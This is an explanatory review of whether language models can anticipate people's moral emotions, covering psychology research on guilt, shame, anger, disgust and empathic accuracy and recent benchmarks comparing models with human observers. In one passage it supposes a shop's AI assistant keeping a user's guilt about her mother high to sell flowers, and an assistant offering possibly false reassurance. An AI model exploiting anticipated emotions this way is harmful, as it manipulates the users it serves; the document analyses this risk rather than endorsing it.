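# AI Systems That Anticipate Users' Moral Emotions: Accuracy, Benefits and Risks

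## What are moral emotions, and what does it mean to anticipate them?

Moral emotions are feelings about right and wrong, such as anger at unfairness, disgust at a degrading act, guilt over harm one has done and shame about the kind of person one is. Large language models, the AI systems that run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, can estimate when a person will have one of these feelings and choose their words accordingly. A chatbot might use that ability to soften a criticism that would otherwise shame a user, or to make her feel too guilty to cancel a subscription. Psychologists have studied moral emotions for more than a century, but they still disagree about them, and this limits what any machine could predict.

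A woman forgets to visit her mother in hospital. The next day, she asks an AI assistant to help her write her mother a message, but doesn't say how she feels. A friend who read the request would probably guess that she feels guilty, or soon will, and a language model can make the same guess. How useful the guess is depends on what causes guilt and what people do when they feel it.

### The four families

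Haidt (2003), in *The Moral Emotions*, defined moral emotions as those that bear on the welfare of society, or at least of someone other than the person judging or acting. They can arise in people who have no stake in the event, and they motivate acts that help others or uphold the social order. For example, readers get angry about an injustice to strangers, but they seldom feel fear on a stranger's behalf. Emotions have these two features to different degrees, so there is no sharp boundary between moral emotions and others. Anger at ethnic cleansing has both features, while violent rage that grows out of sexual frustration has neither. Haidt also described the moral emotions as what remains of human emotion after removing everything a perfectly selfish creature would feel.

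Haidt sorted the moral emotions into four families. People feel contempt, anger and disgust toward others who have done wrong, and shame, embarrassment and guilt about themselves. They feel compassion when others suffer, and gratitude and elevation (the feeling of watching someone do something uncommonly good) when others do good. Haidt counted even the unkind emotions behind ostracism and revenge as moral, because people who feel them care whether others follow the rules.

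Psychologists trace these emotions to appraisal, a person's evaluation of an event, including who caused it, whether it was fair and whether it broke a norm. The experimental study *Shame Withdraws, Guilt Corrects* explains that appraisal theories predict the same outcome can evoke very different emotions, depending on what the person believes caused it. If the woman thinks she simply forgot her mother, she will probably feel guilty. If her brother had promised to remind her, she may be angry with him, and if the ward had closed to visitors that day, she may feel only disappointment.

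The textbook account of the four painful emotions that matter most for persuasion runs as follows.

| Emotion | Appraisal | Behaviour it prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Someone did an unjustified wrong, to me or to another | Confront or punish the wrongdoer |
| Disgust | Someone degraded themselves or others, or broke a norm about the body | Avoid the person, break off contact |
| Guilt | I did something bad, and it hurt someone | Confess, apologise, repair |
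| Shame | There is something wrong with me | Hide, withdraw |

Every row has its critics.

### Anger, disgust and contempt

Fairly strong evidence links anger to the judgment that someone has acted wrongly. Haidt cites questionnaires that Stanley Hall collected in 1898 from over 2,000 people about what made them angry. Many described simple frustration, but even those cases generally included a belief that somebody had acted without any right to. In a later cross-cultural study, participants rated angry episodes higher on unfairness and immorality than on blocked goals. Haidt and John Sabini also found evidence of a wish to punish. They showed people film clips of injustice and asked them to rate alternative endings. Viewers were unsatisfied when the victim forgave and grew from the experience. They preferred the wrongdoer to suffer, to know what the suffering was for and, if possible, to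 suffer in public.

In *The CAD Triad Hypothesis*, Rozin, Lowery and colleagues (1999) predicted that each condemning emotion responds to violations of one of three moral codes described by Richard Shweder and his colleagues: anger to violations of autonomy (harm and individual rights), contempt to violations of community (duty and hierarchy), and disgust to violations of divinity (purity). Students in the United States and Japan read about short situations, such as someone stealing a purse from a blind person, and picked the facial expression or word that best fitted a person witnessing it.

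Students chose anger for violations of rights between 46% and 58% of the time, depending on the country and on whether they were choosing faces or words. They chose disgust for violations of purity between 46% and 79% of the time. For violations of community, they chose contempt much more often when choosing faces (66% of American and 53% of Japanese choices) than when choosing words (28% and 26%).

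Rozin and colleagues did not claim a perfect mapping, and their second study supports that caution. They described the three codes to students and asked which one each situation broke. On average, only 43% of the Americans and 40% of the Japanese chose the most popular answer. The researchers had classed pushing into a queue as an obvious violation of rights, but students in both countries more often called it an offence against the community. If people disagree this much about what is wrong with an act, a forecast of how a given person will feel about it rests on uncertain assumptions. Moreover, the students in the first study were guessing what somebody in the situation would feel rather than reporting their own emotions. That study's percentages therefore measure how widely people share expectations about emotion, and a system could learn those expectations perfectly and still misjudge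 the individual it is talking to.

The link between disgust and purity has drawn the sharpest criticism. Three of the five purity situations involved eating rotten meat, touching a corpse and biting into an apple with a worm in it, which would disgust most people whether or not they thought them immoral. *CAD or MAD?* (2014) reports that purity violations with no hint of infection caused mainly anger and little disgust. Chapman (2018) considers it unsettled which immoral things are disgusting, and some researchers hold that only violations of sexual or bodily norms are. Haidt took a wider view, citing surveys in which people named hypocrisy, betrayal and cruelty as disgusting, though people may say "disgusting" when they are simply angry. The behaviour in the table has better support than the appraisal. People refuse to wear a sweater that a hated person has worn, even after it has been washed.

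*Moral Emotions* (2025), a chapter in a handbook edited by Bertram Malle and Philip Robbins, goes further and concludes that contempt may not be a distinct emotion, since it overlaps with both anger and disgust and English speakers do not always understand the word. The chapter also describes anger as more than an urge to punish. Angry people do retaliate, but they also talk things over with the offender, especially in the longer run, sign petitions and join peaceful protests. What they do depends heavily on their relationship to the person who wronged them. Anger seems to move people towards its cause, but predicting that someone will be angry is separate from predicting whether they will retaliate or try to settle the matter.

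### Guilt and shame

The mainstream way to tell guilt from shame comes from Helen Block Lewis, who proposed in 1971 that guilt is a judgement of something one did and shame a judgement of oneself. Tangney, Youman and Stuewig illustrate the distinction in *Proneness to Shame and Proneness to Guilt* with someone whose remark has hurt a friend's feelings. A person prone to guilt goes over the remark, feels bad for the friend and wants to make up for it. A person prone to shame takes the remark as proof of being a bad friend and a bad person, and is inclined to slink away.

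The event alone therefore doesn't show whether a person feels shame or guilt. Tangney and colleagues report that researchers have found few situations, if any, that reliably produce one and not the other. People mention lying, stealing and failing to help somebody in accounts of both. Tests have also failed to support the old idea that shame is public and guilt private. The person's own words are unreliable too, because people in Western countries tend to avoid the word "shame" and say "guilt" for either. If the woman had written that she felt terribly guilty about her mother, she could have meant that she was sorry about Tuesday or that she thought she was a bad daughter.

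Still, guilt is more likely in her case. Haidt, drawing on a review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues, describes it as overwhelmingly an emotion of close relationships, strongest when the harm also threatens the bond with the person harmed. For the same reason, people who feel neglected by a partner often try to make the partner feel guilty, and often succeed. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, cite a study in which "neglecting a dear one" was among the most frequent causes of guilt, alongside failing at duties, lying, cheating and breaking a diet. But the same study found that hurting others' feelings and failing to meet expectations were among the most frequent causes of shame, and forgetting a hospital visit also does both.

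Miceli and Castelfranchi draw the distinction differently, arguing that shame comes from falling short of the person one wants to be and guilt from holding oneself responsible for harm. They also reject the simple pairing of guilt with repair and shame with hiding. Guilty people sometimes deny that they meant the harm, play it down or decide that the victim deserved it, and some punish themselves, which doesn't help the victim. Ashamed people sometimes apologise and try to change.

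Part of the evidence that shame leads to hiding and guilt to repair may be an artefact of how psychologists measure the two emotions. A widely used questionnaire, the Test of Self-Conscious Affect, asks people to imagine making a mistake at work for which a colleague gets the blame. Keeping quiet and avoiding the colleague is scored as shame, while feeling unhappy and eager to put things right is scored as guilt. Because the answers already include hiding and repairing, we should expect people who score as guilt-prone to be the ones who repair.

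The most useful evidence on shame concerns whether the damage can still be repaired. The meta-analysis *When is shame linked to constructive approach orientation?* (2015) pooled 90 samples with 12,364 people. When the failure was more reparable, shame was linked to constructive responses such as helping others or improving oneself (g = 0.47, close to half a standard deviation). When it was less reparable, the link was negative (g = −0.34). In a further 42 samples that allowed a comparison, shame and guilt had almost the same link to constructive responses when repair was possible (0.44 and 0.43), but differed when it was not (−0.08 and 0.27). *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective* describes a similar result for groups, in which members who feel collective shame, like those who feel collective guilt, favour making amends to the people their group has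 wronged. So if the mother is still in hospital and the woman can go tomorrow, whether she feels shame or guilt may hardly matter for predicting her behaviour, but it could matter a great deal if her mother had died in the night.

Emotion labels also vary across cultures. Haidt notes that most Asian cultures have no separate words for shame and embarrassment. Villagers in Dusun Baguk, in Indonesia, used one word, *malu*, both for the feeling of having broken a norm and for the feeling of merely being near someone of high rank. A system that sorts these users' feelings into English categories will impose a distinction between shame and embarrassment that they don't make.

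### From recognition to anticipation

Recognition means naming the emotion in something a person has already said or done. A system recognises the woman's emotion if she writes "I completely forgot, I feel awful" and it labels the sentence as guilt. Anticipation means predicting the emotion before the person reacts. The system might predict that she will feel guilty when she learns that her mother waited all afternoon. It might also predict how she would feel after reading each of several replies it could send.

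People also anticipate their own moral emotions. Tangney and colleagues, following a 2007 paper by Tangney, Stuewig and Debra Mashek, distinguish the guilt or shame that follows an act from the guilt or shame that a person foresees while still deciding. Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* gives the example of someone who flirted outside a relationship, felt guilty about it, and holds back the next time. Other people can use foreseen guilt to influence a decision, for example with a message that invites the reader to picture how bad she will feel tomorrow. *The Functions of Guilt* also cites a review that found emotion works mainly as feedback, prompting people to reflect and to act differently later, and less by directly causing action. If that is right, the effect of an emotional message may show up in what a user does next week and be hard to see in her next reply.

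Anticipating emotions is more useful for influence than recognising them, because a speaker can do it before sending a message. A speaker who can only recognise emotions learns that a remark has hurt after making it, and can then only try to repair the harm. With anticipation, the speaker can draft several messages, estimate how the reader will appraise each one, what she will feel and what she will then do, and send the one whose likely result best serves the goal. People do this when they rewrite a difficult email, and a language model can do it for every reply. Each estimate can be wrong, and a mistake about the appraisal carries through to the rest. Psychologists use the term empathic accuracy for how closely such a guess matches the person's own report.

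Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that the woman will feel guilty about her mother. It can help her apologise by drafting a message in which she admits she forgot, says she is sorry and offers to come on Thursday at two. In doing so, the assistant accepts her appraisal and helps her act on the urge to make amends.

Or the assistant can tell her that she did nothing wrong, that everyone forgets things and her mother will understand. This aims to change her appraisal of what she did. If she comes to believe that she did no harm, her guilt should fade, and so may some of her urge to call her mother. The reassurance could be fair if she had been working double shifts and her mother had told her not to worry. It could also be false, and the assistant may not be able to tell.

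A shop's AI assistant might instead try to sell her flowers. It might say that her mother must have been watching the door all afternoon, and that a bouquet ordered in the next hour will reach the ward by six. This keeps her guilt high and offers a purchase as the way to relieve it, though the message might be true and her mother might love the flowers. All three replies rest on the same forecast of guilt, so we can't use its accuracy to decide which of them is considerate and which, if any, is manipulative.

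## How accurately do people read one another, and does it make them kinder?

Psychologists were measuring how well people guess each other's thoughts and feelings decades before language models could be tested on the same task. Even couples who have lived together for years miss most of each other's thoughts and feelings, and those who guess well are only slightly happier together. Few studies have looked at whether people use this skill to exploit others.

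### Two ways to score a guess

William Ickes and his colleagues published the older of the two standard methods in 1990. Two people talk while a camera records them, and afterwards each watches the recording alone. The video stops at set points, and each time the person writes down what they were thinking and feeling at that moment, along with a guess at what the other person was thinking and feeling. In a variant, the guesser is a stranger who took no part in the conversation. Several judges then compare each guess with what the other person wrote. *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples* (Hinnekens, Vanhee and colleagues, 2016) describes a scale on which a guess earns 2 points if its content is essentially the same, 1 if it is similar and 0 if it is different.

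Suppose a man writes that he felt guilty for snapping at his wife about money. If she guesses that he felt guilty for snapping at her, the judges would give her 2 points. "Upset about the money" might earn 1 point, and "bored" would earn nothing. If the video stops 12 times, she can earn at most 24 points. With three full matches and one partial match, she would score 7 out of 24, or 29%.

The other method, which Robert Levenson and Anna Ruef introduced in 1992, tracks feelings continuously. Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner used a version of it in *It Takes Two* (2008), filming 14 people as they talked about the most positive and most negative events in their lives that they were comfortable describing. The speakers then watched themselves and moved a slider between 1 (extremely negative) and 9 (extremely positive) to rate how they had felt from moment to moment. Thirty-three observers watched 20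 clips each and used the same slider to rate how they thought the speaker was feeling. The researchers averaged both sets of ratings over five-second stretches and calculated the correlation between them. A correlation of 1 means the ratings rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means one tends to rise as the other falls.

The continuous method picks up changes that a handful of stops would miss, but it doesn't record which emotion the speaker feels. Guilt, shame and anger all sit at the negative end of the slider, so an observer could mistake one for another and still get a perfect score. A correlation also ignores constant error. If a speaker rates herself 2, 3 and then 4, and the observer rates her 6, 7 and then 8, the correlation is 1, even though she is miserable and he thinks she is fairly cheerful. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* (2026),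 an article on why people credit one another with more understanding than they have, therefore separates how well a judgement follows its target from how far above or below the target it sits.

The two methods may not measure the same skill. One study that used both found no correlation between people's scores on them, according to *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* (Hodges, Kezer and colleagues, 2024), a review of research using Ickes's method.

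### What people score

Hinnekens and her colleagues at Ghent University asked 155 couples, together for 12 years on average, to discuss a disagreement for 11 minutes. Each partner then watched a video of the discussion, which stopped every 90 seconds so they could guess what the other had been thinking and feeling. Each made seven guesses about thoughts and seven about feelings. They also watched an argument between a couple they didn't know, and guessed the thoughts and feelings of the partner of the opposite sex. *The Manageability of Empathic (In)accuracy During Couples' Conflict* (2018) reports the average scores.

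| What people guessed | Men's score | Women's score |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's thoughts | 17% | 15% |
| A stranger's feelings | 19% | 16% |
| Their partner's thoughts | 20% | 19% |
| Their partner's feelings | 21% | 22% |

With seven stops, a score of 21% is about 3 points out of 14. Someone could get that score with one full match, one near miss and five wrong guesses. Individual scores for reading a partner's feelings ranged from 0 to 68%.

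In the raw scores, knowing someone for years added only 2 to 6 percentage points of accuracy. That comparison is rough because some people show their feelings more openly and are easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for this, the advantage of reading one's own partner ranged from about 3 to 17 points at the moments they singled out for analysis.

Friends seem to read each other better than strangers do, but not as well as dating partners do. The psychology paper *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* cites a 2003 study by Geoff Thomas and Garth Fletcher that found this pattern. It also cites a 1992 experiment in which male friends read each other better than male strangers did, mainly because they knew about each other's lives. When one of them thought about something that had happened elsewhere, his friend was more likely to know what it was than a stranger was.

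With the continuous method, Zaki and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.47 between strangers' ratings and the speakers' own. Correlations for single clips ranged from −0.82, where the observer's ratings mostly moved in the opposite direction to the speaker's, to 0.99. Observers were more accurate with speakers who described themselves as emotionally expressive, though the average correlation was 0.34 even for the least expressive quarter. Observers' empathy, as self-rated in a questionnaire, had almost no relation to their accuracy (r = 0.04). *Not As Good as You Think* (2014) reports that people with more positive emotion in their lives rate themselves as more empathic but perform worse on this kind of test.

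According to Hodges and colleagues, success with Ickes's method depends more on what the other person says than on nonverbal cues such as facial expressions and body language. This is encouraging for a system that has only a user's words.

### When the person's own report is wrong

Both methods treat the person's own report as the truth, since nobody else has access to the feeling. But the report can be mistaken, because people give it after the event and may misremember how they felt. Steinebach, Stein and Schnell (2025), in *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication*, point out that partners can feel very differently during a quarrel and shortly after it. A man who has calmed down may sincerely report less anger than he felt.

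Other people know what they felt but would rather not write it down, probably including many who felt shame. Differences in word choice can also affect scores. A woman who correctly senses that her husband is ashamed could lose points because he called the feeling guilt.

Steinebach and colleagues tried to reduce the delay by using a messaging app with the ratings built in. For ten days, couples rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were while they were texting, and guessed the same for their partner. Only 51 of the 121 couples who downloaded the app gave enough ratings to be included. Their guesses followed their partner's mood, but also leaned towards their own. If a man is in a bad mood when his wife texts him, he will tend to think she is in one too. Partners are often in similar moods, so this tendency can raise his accuracy score even if he hasn't picked up on how she feels.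 The researchers therefore had to separate the two effects statistically.

### Are accurate people kinder?

The term "empathic accuracy" makes reading others accurately sound like a form of kindness. Hodges and colleagues think the term has misled researchers, and they prefer "thought-feeling accuracy".

The best estimate of how accuracy relates to couples' satisfaction comes from a 2017 meta-analysis by Sened and colleagues, which pooled 21 studies with 2,739 participants. All the studies used Ickes's method with two people who had talked to each other. The correlation between accuracy and satisfaction with the relationship was 0.134, so accuracy accounted for less than 2% of the variation in satisfaction. The correlation was somewhat higher for accuracy about negative emotions (0.171), but for positive emotions the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero (0.068). Satisfaction was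 correlated about as strongly with being read accurately as with reading the other person accurately. An earlier meta-analysis by Fletcher and Patrick Kerr, which included many other kinds of accuracy, found a correlation of 0.03.

Results outside romantic relationships don't fully match this. Blanke, Rauers and Riediger (2016), in *Does Being Empathic Pay Off?*, tested 102 younger and 106 older women and compared their empathic skills with how well they got on with other people. In almost all of the analyses, only skill with positive feelings made a difference, the reverse of the pattern in couples.

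Satisfaction is also a poor measure of kindness. Hodges and colleagues searched 79 papers that used Ickes's method for a closer one, counting any outcome that benefited someone other than the guesser. Only 14 papers had such an outcome. In 13 of them, accuracy was associated with more support or less aggression, though often only for men or only on one part of a questionnaire. In the remaining paper, more accurate people blamed more. Five of the 14 papers measured aggression, and four of those five appear to draw on just two samples of people.

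I would not read much into the figure of 13 out of 14, because 24 of the 79 papers studied romantic couples and another six studied carers or counsellors. Most of these people already had reasons to care about the person they were reading.

 A salesperson may have none.

It is also unclear whether accuracy makes people kinder or kindness makes them more accurate. Kind people may try harder to understand someone who needs help, and so read them more accurately. Other motives have the same effect. Hodges and colleagues note that in one of the first studies with Ickes's method, people were better at reading those they found attractive. In a later experiment, offering people money made them more accurate. The Ghent couples' scores also varied greatly from moment to moment but hardly at all from person to person. If accuracy depends that much on the moment, it may make little sense to ask whether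 accurate people are kinder.

Le, Côté and colleagues (2020), in *The Distinct Effects of Empathic Accuracy*, studied moral emotions directly. In the laboratory, 111 couples took turns asking each other to change something, such as doing more chores or spending less time on the phone. After each discussion, both partners rated from 1 to 10 how ashamed, embarrassed, guilty, angry, contemptuous and resentful they had felt, and estimated their partner's feelings on the same scales. The estimates were close on average. People whose partners wanted them to change rated their own shame, embarrassment and guilt at 3.3, and their partners guessed 3.1. Averages can be close even when individual guesses are far off, so the researchers tested whether couples whose guesses were more accurate also had better discussions. They measured the quality of each discussion by combining the couple's own ratings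 with those of assistants who watched the video.

Discussions went better when partners read each other's shame, embarrassment and guilt accurately. Le and colleagues suggest that these feelings show that someone recognises a fault and cares about the other person, so a partner who notices them has reason to soften. They had also predicted that reading anger and contempt accurately would do harm, but found no such effect. Discussions went worse when people felt angrier, and their partners' accuracy made no detectable difference. The study can't show that accuracy caused the better discussions, because couples who get on well may also find it easier to let their guilt show.

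### Preferring not to know

Accurate guesses can be painful. A woman who correctly infers that her boyfriend is attracted to her friend may be worse off for knowing it. In 1997, Ickes and Jeffry Simpson proposed that partners are usually motivated to understand each other but become less accurate when the truth would threaten the relationship.

Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment with dating couples. In *When the Head Protects the Heart*, Simpson, Ickes and Blackstone (1995) had partners rate people of the opposite sex in front of each other. Some couples rated very attractive people, and others rated less attractive ones. Each partner then watched a video of the session and guessed what the other had been thinking and feeling. The least accurate were people who were close to their partner, felt insecure about the relationship and had rated the very attractive people. A statistical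 analysis suggested that the threat they perceived accounted for their lower accuracy.

*When Accuracy Hurts* (Simpson, Ickes and Grich, 1999), however, found that people who were very anxious about their relationships were more accurate in a similarly threatening situation. *Attachment and the management of empathic accuracy in relationship-threatening situations* (Simpson, Kim and colleagues, 2011) found that people who avoid closeness were less accurate in two studies, one with married couples and one with dating couples. But *Love Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that avoidant people also misread their partners' positive emotions in conversations about love. That is harder to explain as protection from bad news, unless they find closeness itself threatening.

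In a 2003 study of whether accuracy can harm a relationship, Simpson, Ickes and Minda Oriña filmed married couples as they tried to resolve a problem. When one partner's thoughts threatened the relationship, only spouses who guessed those thoughts accurately felt less close afterwards.

The Ghent study tested both halves of the theory and found little support for either. Partners were no less accurate about the thoughts and feelings that threatened them most. Accuracy about threats to the relationship didn't make people feel less close or put them in a worse mood. Men who accurately read feelings that threatened their own self-image did feel less close to their partner (β = −0.40), but the researchers hadn't predicted this, and it was one of 32 effects they estimated, so it could easily be due to chance.

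These null results don't refute the theory, because the couples were generally happy and their quarrels were mild, with an average threat rating of about 2 on a scale that went up to 7. Steinebach and colleagues report that other recent work has also failed to confirm the theory fully, although studies of people with severe psychological symptoms have found the pattern. It seems that some people miss painful truths in some situations, but researchers don't yet know how common this is and haven't shown that a motive is responsible. A man who finds another woman attractive has good reason to hide it from his girlfriend, which would make his thoughts harder to read even if she wanted to know them.

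### Using the skill on someone

Hodges and colleagues mention people who use emotional insight to do harm, such as con artists, sexual abusers who groom children, and people who make their partners doubt their own minds. They add that research evidence for such uses is still fairly limited, perhaps because they are rare and perhaps because few people would admit to them in a study.

The most direct evidence concerns a different skill. In *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011) measured emotion-regulation knowledge, or knowing how to manage emotions effectively. In their first study, people who cared more about being moral behaved more generously in a social dilemma, where individual and group interests conflict, and this link was stronger among people with more emotion-regulation knowledge. In the second study, people higher in Machiavellianism,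 the tendency to manipulate others for one's own ends, did more to harm those around them. This link was also stronger among people with more emotion-regulation knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's press release about the work, *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, gives humiliating co-workers as an example of such harm.

So the same knowledge seems to make good intentions more effective and bad ones more damaging. But the two studies measured people's existing traits and knowledge and didn't give anyone a new skill or motive. They also didn't measure empathic accuracy, which is a different ability, since a person can see exactly how a colleague feels without knowing how to change it.

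Most attempts to influence people are neither purely generous nor purely cruel. Someone who wants to change their partner might, for example, be trying to get a husband to see a doctor. Hinnekens and colleagues reasoned that a person who wants a partner to change would benefit from knowing which "buttons to push". They had found in an earlier study that people who put certain kinds of pressure on their partners during an argument also read those partners' thoughts and feelings more accurately. But accuracy may not be enough to bring about the change. In the study by Le and colleagues, people whose partners read their emotions well were no more willing to make the change.

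These studies give little reason to trust or fear people just because they read feelings well. How people use the skill probably depends on what they want, but nobody in this research has tested that directly for empathic accuracy. A proper test would tell some participants how another person really felt, give some of them a helpful goal and others a selfish one, and compare how they treated that person. Hodges and colleagues acknowledge ethical limits on how much opportunity researchers can give people to hurt each other.

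## Do models know what a person feels, or what an observer would guess?

Language models are very good at estimating what an average observer would think a person feels. They are less accurate about what the person says she felt, but so are human observers. In several recent tests, the models came closer to the person's own report than individual observers did. A model's score depends heavily on whether the test takes its correct answers from the person's own report, observers' guesses, expert opinion or psychological theory.

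### Tests on which models beat people

Oded, Rubin and colleagues (2026), in *Reading between the lines*, tested GPT-4, Claude and Gemini on transcripts of videos of people telling emotional stories from their own lives. They compared the models with 127 students, some of whom read the same transcripts while others watched the videos. The models matched or beat the students on both positive and negative emotions. The study measured empathic accuracy, which by convention means how closely a guess matches the speaker's own report, so it is some of the most direct evidence that models can read what people feel. However, someone who tells an emotional story on camera is probably trying to be understood, which may not be true of a user who wants help with a message to her mother.

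The gap was wider on standard tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five of these tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81%, while people had averaged 56% in the original validation studies. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Alfonso is fictional, so there is no real feeling to check the answer against. The test's creators took the correct answers from appraisal theory, so a high score shows that a model can identify what psychologists expect people to feel. In three of the five tests, the test-taker chooses the best way to handle an emotion instead of identifying what someone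 feels, and the correct answers come from experts or from theories of coping and conflict.

Most of the questions are publicly available, so the models may have seen some of them in training. But memorization can't easily explain the results of the second half of the study, in which ChatGPT-4 wrote new questions. These were about as difficult for 467 people as the original questions, and few of the new scenarios closely resembled the original ones.

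*GPT-4 accurately predicts human emotions at phenomenological and neural levels* used people's own feelings as the correct answer. 519 people watched emotional videos or looked at images and rated their feelings on 48 scales, covering emotions and more general states. GPT-4's ratings closely matched theirs. The researchers could also use GPT-4's ratings in place of human ones to map emotional responses in brain scans from 97 people. This task is close to anticipation, since GPT-4 rated the scenes without any information about the viewers' reactions. But everyone who watches a video sees the same thing, whereas an event in someone's own life has a history that strangers don't know, so they can more easily misjudge how that person feels.

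### GPT-4 and the average reader

*GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (Tak and Gratch, 2024) was an early test of whose point of view a model's answers reflect. It began with 200 short stories that other researchers had written, each to suggest one of 20 emotions without describing the character's reaction. In one, a student does badly on a quiz because her section leader forgot to assign the readings and then refuses to raise her grade. GPT-4 rated how angry, disgusted or happy each character would be. Its ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.89 for both anger and disgust. Those average ratings, which served as the correct answers, were observers' views of a fictional character, as in many of the emotional intelligence questions.

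They then turned to 1,200 short accounts of real events. Each account's writer had rated how they appraised the event, and five readers had each tried to estimate those ratings. The table shows agreement on the appraisals that matter most to anger and guilt, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Appraisal | Average reader and author | GPT-4 and author | GPT-4 and average reader |
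|---|---|---|---|
| The author was responsible | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Someone else was responsible | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| The event broke a social norm | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

GPT-4's answers agreed more with the average reader's than with the author's on 20 of the dataset's 21 appraisals, and also on the name of the emotion. Tak and Gratch conclude that GPT-4 has learned the viewpoint of a general observer.

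But the average reader hardly did better than GPT-4 at matching the author, so people show a similar gap. Authors know things that their accounts leave out. A reader told that a woman forgot to visit her mother in hospital will probably think she broke a norm, but the woman may know that her mother had asked for a quiet day.

Part of the gap also arises because averaging five readers cancels out many of their individual quirks, while the author's remain. Most sensible guessers will therefore agree better with the average reader than with the author. Single readers agreed with one another at only 0.54 on whether the event broke a norm, lower than GPT-4's agreement with the author. So GPT-4 could stand in for a small panel of readers, and these figures don't show that it understands authors any worse than the panel does.

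### Scoring models against people's own reports

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people in the United States, who chose from 28 labels to describe the emotions each of their posts expressed. Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task.

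The researchers scored the guesses with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of guessed emotions that the author had chosen, and recall is the share of the author's chosen emotions that were guessed. The models scored 0.40, similar readers 0.32 and dissimilar readers 0.28. The models outperformed similar readers only on recall. Averaged across emotions, the models found 50% of what the authors had chosen, while similar readers found 29%. Both had a precision of 38%, so most of their guesses were wrong. Some posts contained few clues to the author's emotions. One author introduced a pet dove called Toki with a smiley, and labelled the post with love, excitement and optimism.

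The word a person uses for their own feeling can differ from an observer's guess, and both can be reasonable. For *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 33,000 Reddit posts in which people named their own feelings, in phrases such as "I feel guilty", and blanked out the emotion word. GPT-4o supplied the exact word 31% of the time. Its word matched the writer's 39% of the time on a broader profile of eight basic emotions plus positive and negative sentiment. Showing GPT-4o four similar posts with their answers raised these figures to 36% and 44%.

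The researchers then picked 213 posts where GPT-4o's word and the author's had different profiles, and asked three experts on emotion which word fitted better, without telling them whose word was whose. By majority vote, the experts preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. The experts often disagreed with one another, so the small difference means little. If the experts' choices had been treated as the correct answers, many of GPT-4o's errors would have counted as correct.

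In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked people in Britain and the United States to describe a recent emotional event and select every emotion they had felt from 20 groups of words. For 500 of the 1,000 stories, five observers each guessed what the narrator had selected. On negative emotions, Claude had an average F1 of 0.64 per story, GPT-5.2 had 0.63 and the observers had 0.56. The observers did better on positive emotions, averaging 0.62, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 for Claude. When the researchers pooled the guesses across stories instead, the models and observers were about equal on positive emotions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may score higher.

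These scores partly reflect how Sun and colleagues collected the stories. To help people write them, a chatbot asked a series of questions, including how the situation had left them feeling, and worked the answers into the text. One parent whose flight to Disneyland Paris was cancelled described feeling "very, very angry and heartbroken", so a model reading the story doesn't have to infer that the parent was angry. CAREBench therefore mostly tests recognition, and a model could do well on it but still be poor at anticipating the same feelings.

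Results for speech are less favourable. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) used 273 recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. It measured agreement with a statistic similar to a correlation that also penalises ratings that are consistently too high or too low. Human observers' ratings of how pleasant the speakers felt agreed with the speakers' own ratings at 0.35. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B, working from transcripts, reached 0.34. Neither the observers nor any of the models could tell how calm or excited the speakers felt.

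The same model's agreement on pleasantness rose to 0.8 for the recordings scored as most personally important to the speaker, and fell to near zero for those with low scores. This would be encouraging for predicting moral emotions, because people usually feel guilty or angry about things that matter to them. But gpt-oss-20B also assigned the importance scores, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them for obvious errors. Pleasantness alone also can't distinguish guilt from anger.

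### Anger, shame, guilt and disgust

In CAREBench, both models and people recognised anger much more reliably than the other three painful moral emotions. The table shows F1 scores against the narrators' own reports.

| Emotion group | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry, frustrated, annoyed | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Ashamed, humiliated, embarrassed | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
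| Guilty, blameworthy, repentant | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Disgust, distaste, revulsion | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The comparison is somewhat biased in anger's favor, because the anger group includes frustration, which isn't always a moral emotion, and because F1 scores tend to be lower for emotions that fewer people report.

The models attributed shame sparingly. Claude named it roughly half as often as narrators reported it. When Claude did name shame, the narrator had reported it 64% of the time, compared with 32% for human observers. But Claude identified only 31% of the narrators who reported shame, about the same share as the observers did. An assistant with this profile would usually miss a user's shame, but would seldom attribute shame to a user who didn't feel it.

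Human observers made the opposite mistake with guilt, naming it about one and a half times as often as narrators reported it. An observer can see that someone has done wrong without knowing whether they feel guilty. Some narrators may also have felt guilty but chosen not to report it.

The models did worse than people at recognizing disgust. GPT-5.2 identified only 11% of the narrators who reported it. *Beyond Sentiment Classification* (2026) similarly found that disgust and surprise were the hardest emotions for two models from the company Mistral, even after further training on emotional text. As noted earlier, people sometimes say "disgusting" when they are angry. If some CAREBench narrators did the same, a model could correctly infer what they felt without selecting disgust.

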